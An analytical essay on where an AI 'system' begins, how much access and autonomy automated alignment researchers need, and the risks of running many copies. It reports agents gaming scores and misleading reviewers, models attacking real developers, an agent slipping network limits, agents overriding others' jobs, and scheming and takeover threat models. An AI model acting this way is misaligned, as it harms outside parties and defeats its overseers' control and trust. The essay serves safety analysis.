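In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system". They trace most official definitions to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose wording blurred the line between models and systems further with each revision between 2019 and 2024. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds at least an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition a model alone is never a system, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treat it as the simplest kind of system.

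Writers on catastrophic risk also differ over how much to count as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues include prompts and databases the model retrieves text from, but treat tools and access as affordances of the system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* includes tools, memory, access controls and monitoring. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use "AI macrosystem" for a collection of models, other software and humans. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the deployment. The widest meaning adds society's defences. Stix and colleagues' state of vulnerability is a condition of society rather than of any one AI, and Carlsmith's countermeasures also extend to the wider world.

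Suppose that a company uses a capable model to find flaws in hospital software, and a regulator asks whether the system could shut down a country's hospitals. The answer changes each time the boundary moves outwards:

| What "system" includes | What this adds to the example | Could it shut down the hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompts and software | The prompt contains the manual for an attack tool, and the model can write working attacks | Yes, if someone connects it to them |
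| Those plus tools and permissions | The model runs on a machine with no network connection and can only file reports | No |
| All the company's deployed systems and their infrastructure | Other agents turn the reports into software updates and install them in hospitals automatically | Yes, through a sabotaged update |
| These plus society's defences | Hospitals try each update on a few isolated machines first, and can work on paper for a week | Probably not |

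A wider boundary can thus make the same model look more or less dangerous. The engineer who approved the machine with no network connection was right about that machine, but missed that it could reach the hospitals through its reports. Clymer and colleagues try to catch such cases by asking whether each part of the macrosystem could cause a catastrophe by itself, and then whether several parts could do so by interacting.

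### Judging a system in its context of use

Safety engineers already analyse aircraft, cars and medical devices this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this approach "downstream" safety, as opposed to the "upstream" study of what AI models can do in general. Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and traces the faults that could cause it. The hazards and remedies depend on where people use the device. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

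Engineers can also analyse a component without knowing how it will be used, and a safety standard for cars provides for this, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice. Even an electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, alone or with other motors, and analysing every arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

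McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in some tests tens of percent of attempts to get around an AI's safeguards succeed. They say that whether such a high rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

The comparison with robots has a limit, however. An engineer can take a factory robot's context as given, because the robot will not move itself to a care home. If an AI can enlarge its own access, the analysis also has to cover the contexts it could get itself into.

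The main weakness of all these definitions is that a system must be judged again whenever its access changes. Sharkey and colleagues want an audit for every proposed change in affordances, including a wider release, a new plug-in or a relaxed guardrail, and again when the prompts or retrieval databases change. Stix and colleagues would repeat their questions at regular intervals and whenever the risks change, for example when a more capable AI takes over the email inbox. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers do most of their analysis by hand, and consider this unworkable given the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. If a developer can switch twenty tools on or off separately, there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, or about a million.

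A developer can avoid much of this work by assessing the system with the largest set of affordances it ever expects to grant. If the system could not cause a catastrophe with all twenty tools, it could not cause one with fewer, provided that its safeguards stay in place. The larger the set, the closer this comes to a model-level judgement. The extreme case is what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. But a capable model may fail such a test even though it would be safe with the few tools its job requires.

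Small risks also add up over many deployments. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one period of deployment. If a thousand deployments each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The figure would be lower if the risks shared a cause, such as a single model that is misaligned in either all of the deployments or none of them.

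Some changes are never assessed because nobody proposes them. For example, a website that an agent already has permission to visit might start renting out computing power. The agent's reachable capabilities would then grow, even though its developer's list of affordances and permissions stayed the same.

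## How much autonomy and access AI research agents are given

An email assistant can do its job without internet access or permission to delete messages. An AI that does alignment research is harder to restrict, because experiments on AI systems require much of the access that a rogue AI would exploit. In setting (c), the hypothetical model has internet access, permission to change training code, and other kinds of access that it lacks in the closed cluster of setting (b). A developer can grant these separately, and some are much more useful for research, or much more dangerous, than others.

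### Seven kinds of access

| Access | Research it makes possible | Harm it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Analysing data, building tools, testing small models | Attacking other machines on the same network, destroying files |
| A computing budget | Trying many ideas, repeating experiments to rule out luck | Doing large amounts of work that nobody asked for |
| The internet | Reading new papers, downloading public models and data | Attacking outsiders, leaking secrets, obeying malicious instructions on websites |
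| Starting training runs | Finding out whether a change in training improves a model's behaviour | Training a model with hidden faults or aims |
| Changing shared code | Improving the software that all the laboratory's researchers use | Weakening the monitoring, planting flaws that affect every later model |
| Starting further agents | Splitting up a project and following many leads at once | Producing more activity than people can review |
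| Reaching model weights | Studying a model's inner workings and editing them | Copying the weights out of the laboratory |

Many of the worst outcomes require a combination of kinds of access. To steal a model's weights or leak other secrets, an agent needs both access to them and a route out of the laboratory, such as an internet connection. An agent that can change training code and start training runs could pass its own aims on to its successor without going online. A developer who considers each kind of access separately can miss these dangers.

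Developers can also grant narrower versions of most of these powers. For example, an agent can propose changes to shared code that take effect only when a person approves them, or send training data to a service that trains a secret model and reports the scores. Research agents seldom need the power that *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* calls "system management", which includes handling passwords and access controls. An agent with that power may be able to give itself everything else in the table.

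After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. When it began moving work with its new model Astra into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

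### Scales of autonomy

Some researchers have tried to rank AI systems by their autonomy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose five levels:

- Level 0: the system only responds to prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms their use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans with several steps, and people check its work along the way.
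- Level 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment.

Toh and Jain would use the levels to help decide who may use a system. Tier 1, which consists of limited systems for learning, would be open to everyone. Tier 2, for research and development, would have checks on users that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3, for the most capable systems, would be open only to vetted organisations, and providers would keep a record of how the systems are used. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier. Autonomy at level 3 or 4 would push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability scores suggest Tier 2, because autonomy "multiplies the consequence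 of any single misuse or malfunction".

Toh and Jain list alignment research among the uses of Tier 2, but they put any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, even if its purpose is harmless. A university group that wanted to run an automated alignment researcher for days might therefore need the same kind of vetting as a defence company.

On this scale, a model's level of autonomy depends mostly on what it is permitted to do. With the same weights, the hypothetical model would be at level 0 in setting (a), where it only answers questions, and at level 3 or 4 in setting (c). Level 4 is ambiguous, though, because an AI that "can" acquire resources may have its developer's permission, or may be good enough at hacking to do so without it. As Toh and Jain point out, anyone who downloads a model with published weights can turn it into an agent with tools, so its level of autonomy on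 the day of release is a poor guide to how people will use it.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how they work. A level 1 agent follows a script and has no memory, like a simple customer-service bot. A level 2 agent, such as Siri or Alexa, has limited memory and can plan particular tasks. A level 3 agent plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results in a continuous loop. A level 4 agent also examines its past behaviour, revises its strategies and coordinates with other agents. A level 5 agent has lasting goals, general abilities and values aligned with those of humans.

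This comes closer to measuring the AI, but it measures the whole agent, often including memory and planning software that a developer has added to the model. The two scales can rate the same system very differently. An agent that learns from its mistakes but needs approval for every action would be at level 4 on Su and colleagues' scale, but no higher than level 2 on Toh and Jain's. A simple script with authority to delete a company's files would rank low on the first scale and high on the second. Level 5 is also a strange end point for a scale of autonomy, because an AI could act completely independently without sharing anyone's values.

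How much an AI does between human decisions depends on both its permissions and its ability. Permission to work for a week makes little difference to a model that loses track of its task after an hour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A developer can therefore increase an AI's autonomy without deciding to, by upgrading the model and leaving its permissions unchanged.

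### How much access alignment research needs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents worked on ten alignment failures. The project gives some idea of how much access is enough for such work. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the failure out of a small public model. In each round, an agent searched the web, chose a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. The agents could read one another's results and code.

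The agents' freedom had clear limits. A monitoring model had to approve the code before a training run, and another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to use any test data. A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents never saw the test questions. They did not know that one of the tests existed, and the operating system blocked their access to its data, so the researchers did not have to trust them to leave it alone.

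On that hidden test, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The humans covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

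The agents also needed little direction. Chen and colleagues gave them a human researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs, and the results were about the same as in 30 runs without one. People had still chosen the problems and built the tests, which probably mattered more than any suggestion about methods.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up one at a time in runs on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum for sharing results and 17.1% without it. Removing the literature survey reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence, since each condition was run only once and the agents without internet presumably still had the survey. But it suggests that, for this kind of research, a developer could replace internet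 access with a good library.

The agents needed few of the kinds of access in the table. They ran code, had a small computing budget and started short training runs on models whose weights were already public. They did not need to change the laboratory's shared code or start further agents. On Toh and Jain's scale, they worked without human checks for as long as level 3 requires, but they had little authority beyond the next half-hour of training.

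Another experiment came closer to the situation that matters most for safety, in which an AI helps to train a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Even without access to its successor's weights, an AI in this position chooses some of what the successor learns, and a misaligned AI would want that influence.

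More ambitious research will probably need more access. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so studying them could take many long, expensive runs. To make those runs realistic, researchers may also have to give the AI under study the tools and permissions that would make its failures dangerous.

Limiting an agent's access does not ensure that its research is sound. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues found, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer. An agent can do either without an internet connection. An agent can also do bad research without bad motives. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment questions are hard for people to judge, so automated research on them could look convincing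 and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AIs notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was aligned. Even if the AI doing the research never had enough access to cause a catastrophe, its errors could lead to one caused by the next model.

### When the researcher is misaligned

Deliberate sabotage is the subject of Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). The map sets out ways in which an AI that does AI research could cause a loss of control, particularly by passing its misalignment on to later systems. It applies to an AI that meets three conditions:

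1. Its developer uses it for AI research and development.
2. It is capable enough to automate at least part of that work.
3. It is misaligned and inclined to scheme, which means taking covert action towards goals that its developer does not share.

Apollo Research does not assume that such an AI carries out every step perfectly or escapes detection. The map covers only cases in which the AI takes the harmful actions without human help.

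An automated alignment researcher meets the first condition by definition and has to meet the second to be useful. The remaining condition, scheming, is difficult to rule out because a scheming AI would hide it. The cheating in Chen and colleagues' experiment is not conclusive evidence of scheming, since the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A developer who cannot rule out scheming can still limit an AI's access, but the conditions do not specify how much access the AI has. An AI that only proposes training data and an AI that can rewrite the training code would both meet the first condition if their developer used them for this work, even though the second would have many more ways to cause harm. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding when to worry than for deciding how much access is safe.

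### Incidents in which access mattered

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. In *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, Lagonsin (2026) describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, because the agents had internet access and the filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

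In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, and AISI said the test did not reflect how those organisations use it.

The agents could reach the targets only because the set-up gave them an internet connection. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its future tests. But the set-up does not easily explain the difference between the models. Unless Mythos 5 had far more runs than the others, or much looser conditions, it was more inclined or better able to attack.

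Anthropic has described four other incidents in which the set-up was more to blame. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Attacking a target after being told this shows that a model has the skill, but not that it would knowingly attack a real target.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was doing search tasks on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

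The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until October 1. It had already improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those upgrades had proved insufficient.

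The gap and the failed shutdown were faults in the set-up, while the skill to find the gap and the readiness to use it came from the model. Its use of the gap is weaker evidence about motives than Mythos 5's attacks are, because an agent learning to search has an obvious reason to look for information wherever it can.

OpenAI's pause applied only to using its most capable models with tools. The company could still use weaker models with tools and its most capable models without them. The pause would have interrupted any alignment research by agents running on the most capable models.

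In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer allow frontier models to access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On November 18, the company gave more detail, describing a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that also stops the output if the control system becomes unavailable (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of the research environment, and it does not claim that escape is impossible. California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing environments.

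These restrictions apply during the research stage, while OpenAI is still developing the model. Before employees can use a model more widely, the company tests how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use the same weights with far more access, including to the internet and company systems. Much of OpenAI's automated research probably takes place after this review, when safety depends less on keeping the model offline and more on how it behaves and whether the monitoring works.

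## How many copies run and how much computing they use

Two laboratories could give the same model identical tools and permissions and still have very different systems, if one has enough chips to run a hundred agents and the other has enough for a hundred thousand. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, adds to what the model can do without changing its weights. Using more compute on each task, by letting an instance reason for longer or try several times, improves its answers. Running more instances increases the total amount of work they do.

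### More thinking per task

The returns to repeated attempts are easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 99% chance in a hundred. After that, more tries add almost nothing. The gains level off sooner if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, and there are no gains on problems it can never solve.

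The formula also assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. This is easy for a software exploit, which either works or doesn't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model built working exploits for about $1,000 per version (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A tester with a budget of $10 per version might have concluded that the same weights could not do it.

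In alignment research, it is often hard to tell good answers from bad ones, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. When a score is noisy, more attempts also give more chances of a lucky result, and most of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' experiment relied on such luck. Repeated attempts may therefore help someone attacking software more than someone studying alignment, even with the same model and budget.

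### Converting instances into researchers

For the number of instances, a rough headcount gives a sense of scale. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, compare agents with workers by the hours they put in. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Allowing for speed as well gives

researcher-equivalents = *N* × *s* × *h* / 40,

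where *N* is the number of instances, *s* is how fast each works relative to a person, and *h* is how many hours a week it works. The formula takes for granted that an instance's work is as good as a human researcher's.

Suppose the hypothetical model works five times as fast as a person. In setting (a), one researcher consults it throughout a 40-hour week. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports from Anthropic's study of its own staff that an agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session, which would leave eight hours of work a week. The agents in (b) and (c) run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a researcher works, so each does the work of 5 × 4.2 = 21 researchers.

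Some work has to happen in sequence, however. A researcher can't analyse an experiment before running it, and nine agents can't write the nine steps of a proof at once if each step depends on the one before. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law for this. If a share *f* of a project is sequential, *N* agents finish it at most

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*)

times as fast as one agent would. Multiplying by 21 shows how many times faster the agents in (b) and (c) would finish the project than one human working alone.

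| Setting | Instances | Headcount with no discount | Speed if 1% is sequential | Speed if 10% is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) | 100 | 2,100 | 1,055 | 193 |
| (c) | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 2,098 | 210 |

Even with a discount of 1%, running a thousand times as many agents only doubles the speed, and with a discount of 10%, it raises the speed by 9%. These figures overstate the gain, because a training run that takes a day still takes a day when the agent waiting for it thinks five times as fast as a person.

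The discount applies only to agents working on the same project, though. If the 100,000 agents split into a thousand groups of a hundred, each with its own project, they would get much more done in total, provided that someone could find a thousand projects worth doing and check the results.

The same reasoning applies to harm, though the discount may be smaller. Once one agent has found a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, a different agent can attack each hospital, with little need to wait for the others. If alignment research is more sequential than such attacks, moving from (b) to (c) increases the model's danger faster than its usefulness. The opposite is also possible, since Chen and colleagues' ten alignment failures were separate problems that agents could work on in parallel, while a takeover might involve long stretches of planning in which each step depends on the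 last.

None of this is precise enough to set a threshold. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", each equivalent to a human on tasks AI could already do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range.

### How fast the possible number is growing

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. Bogaart and colleagues explain that improvements in running models can be much larger than the raw speed of the chips suggests.

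This is awkward for a threshold that applies to one instance. Suppose a developer can run 20,000 copies of a model when it tests one of them. If its capacity grows as fast as Li's estimate, it can run 92,000 copies a year later and more than 420,000 the year after that. The test result for one copy would still be correct, but it would describe a shrinking part of what the developer could do with the model. The developer could compensate by stating how many copies each test result is meant to cover and testing again before running more.

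Setting (c) would also need only a small share of projected computing capacity. Li and Bye project that the hardware manufactured between 2025 and 2027 could run enough agents, using today's most capable models, to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Even at the lower figure, 100,000 agents would use about 0.3% of that capacity. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

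### What happens when agents share the work

A large number of OpenAI's agents worked together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions this case, but also cites research in which a single agent often did as well as a team of copies of itself, and in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks across 260 configurations.

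Paliskara and colleagues ran their own experiments on agents that work for different people. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Each team's score was the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible outcome. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30%, while a single "coordinator" agent that received all the researchers' requests scored 64%. When the agents in a team could not message one another, the team's score was 7%.

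Between teams of 4 and teams of 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5, and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The returns to extra agents can level off well before Amdahl's law predicts, because most of the extra agents do nothing.

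GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at total output would have had a reason to prefer those runs.

Across 77 scenarios in four environments, the teams generally did worse than the coordinator, for varying reasons. When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the agent that finalised it had been sent an important request in at least 94% of runs, but had that request in its working context in at most 67%. In a simulated clinic, the agents for urgent patients too often accepted an alternative to a same-day appointment. Stricter instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams there from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, which suggests that the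 teams could share work well but did not do so by default.

### Harm that a test of one agent would miss

A laboratory would usually give its research agents a common goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied such teams in *Aligning AI Teams*, where all the agents cooperated and ran the same Claude model. Either one agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the job among eight coders.

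The instructions called for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and even if the other 73 are discharged at $500 each, the average is $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

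With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs written by teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The gap was therefore larger for the more capable models on this task, but not on the second, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

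Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. They used another model to review the transcripts and found that teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for about 84% of it. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

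A test of one agent could not have revealed this failure, because a single agent has no other agent to leave the problem to. The failure also required no bad intentions, since each coder mostly kept to its assigned part, as developers train agents to do. In an automated alignment project, the equivalent would be a hundred agents each improving one component of a training process while none checks how the resulting model behaves.

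The experiment does not show that the number of agents alone caused the harm, because moving from one agent to nine also introduced a manager, a division of labour and narrow instructions. Peer review and group chats did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The number of agents and the weights stayed the same, so the original failure had much to do with how the researchers had organised the team.

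The largest teams in either study had about fifty agents, and nobody knows whether the same remedies would work for 100,000. Finding out would take a lot of computing. Paliskara and colleagues calculate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens. A realistic test of setting (c) would be close to an actual deployment of 100,000 agents.

### Why copies fail together

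The risk from running many copies also depends on whether they fail independently or all at once. Suppose that each of 100,000 copies has a 1% chance of behaving badly. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 copies will misbehave, leaving about 99,000 that could notice. If the cause is instead a flaw in the weights that shows up in every copy under the same conditions, there is a 99% chance that no copy misbehaves and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of bad copies is 1,000 in both cases, but only in the second could all the copies acting as monitors fail along with the copies they monitor.

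Two experiments show milder versions of this. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had all received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left all of them worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, while no agent did. The paper attributes this to the agents being too similar and reacting to the same information. People vary more, so some of them take the emptier road.

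*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. Groups of nine agents had to spread themselves across services with limited capacity. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other they saw different numbers. Both versions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. In two models, the agents chose each service about as often in one version as in the other, but the groups that shared a number left more capacity unused.

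A developer can therefore reduce some correlated failures by giving copies different information. This would not help with a flaw that appears whatever the prompt contains. To catch such a flaw, the developer would need monitors built on a different model, preferably one trained differently.

Similarity might also help copies that turned against their developer, because agents with the same weights and aims could reach the same decision without communicating. The experiments suggest that copies are good at doing the same thing but bad at dividing up work. An attempt to take over would probably require both, so their poor teamwork gives some protection at present. Relying on that protection would be unwise, because a developer who makes agents better at working together on research may also make them better at working together on anything else.

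### Whether the number belongs to the model

Carlsmith writes that humanity is more vulnerable to AIs that could disempower it when they have more ways to succeed, when success is easier, and when fewer AIs could do it with less coordination. This suggests asking how many copies of a model it would take to cause a catastrophe, rather than whether the model is dangerous.

The threshold *n*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of copies that would have a realistic chance of success with given tools and against given defences. A system is dangerous if at least *n*<sub>min</sub> copies might act together. The threshold depends largely on the model, because better training can lower it, while the number of copies running depends on the deployment.

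If *n*<sub>min</sub> is 1, it makes sense to say that the model itself is dangerous, since anyone with the weights and a single server has everything needed to cause a catastrophe. If it is 100,000, the danger comes from the weights and a data centre together, and a thief with only ten chips could do little with the weights. One can still say that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe when somebody runs 100,000 copies of it, but with no limit on the number of copies, this description might fit many models that nobody considers dangerous.

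Other people's AIs are part of the defences. Carlsmith mentions that well-behaved AIs competing in the economy would make it harder for rogue ones to gain outsized money and influence, although he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this. If he is right about the competition, 100,000 rogue copies would be more dangerous in a world with a million other agents than in a world with a billion. Growth in computing capacity would then raise both *n*<sub>min</sub> for some kinds of takeover and the number of copies a developer can run.

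All this gives a developer a reason to limit the number of copies, and some weapons treaties limit quantities too. But a quota is easy to raise. A finding that a hundred copies are safe gives little assurance if an engineer can start ten thousand by editing one line of a configuration file. An agent with permission to start other agents might be able to do so without the engineer. Researchers who are short of time will also want more agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, which is much faster than hardware grows.

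The total number of chips is a firmer limit than a quota, because data centres take time to build. A cautious developer could therefore judge a model by the largest number of copies that the developer's hardware could run, whatever the current quota. This number would be small for a university group with a few servers, but for the largest companies it would be so high, and would rise so quickly, that the judgement would be close to a model-level one. Laws based only on the computing power used in training also don't cover this growth.

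A strict quota also hinders alignment research, because it limits the computing power that Carlsmith's sweet spot depends on. If *n*<sub>min</sub> for some model were 10,000, a limit of 100 copies would leave a comfortable margin, but 100 copies might be too few for the research to move much faster than the development of the next model.

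## Measuring danger by the pace of a laboratory's research

A developer can measure what copies of its AI achieve together, rather than count them, by checking whether its AI is improving faster than it did before AI helped with the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track AI that speeds up AI development. Faster research harms nobody directly, but it makes every other danger arrive sooner. If a laboratory would have had two years between the first AI that greatly helps alignment research and the first that could take over, doubling the pace of development leaves it one year. Alignment research would have to go twice as fast to get the same amount done, and it may not, because its results are often hard to check.

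A laboratory's pace of development depends on its models and their tools and permissions, but also on how many researchers it employs, how good their ideas are, how many chips they have for experiments, and how they divide the work between people and agents. Pace is therefore a property of the whole laboratory, which is broader than most meanings of "system". The closest is Clymer and colleagues' "AI macrosystem", which also includes people.

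### Anthropic's threshold

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, which is close to a model-level threshold. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

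- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that progress will probably speed up further if the trend continues.

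Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9<sup>2</sup>).

Researchers would have to get far more than twice as much done to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Combining this with Anthropic's example gives

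overall speed-up = (1 + √*u*) / 2,

where *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour. Doubling the overall pace then requires *u* = 9. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, rising to perhaps 10 as researchers use up the easier ideas.

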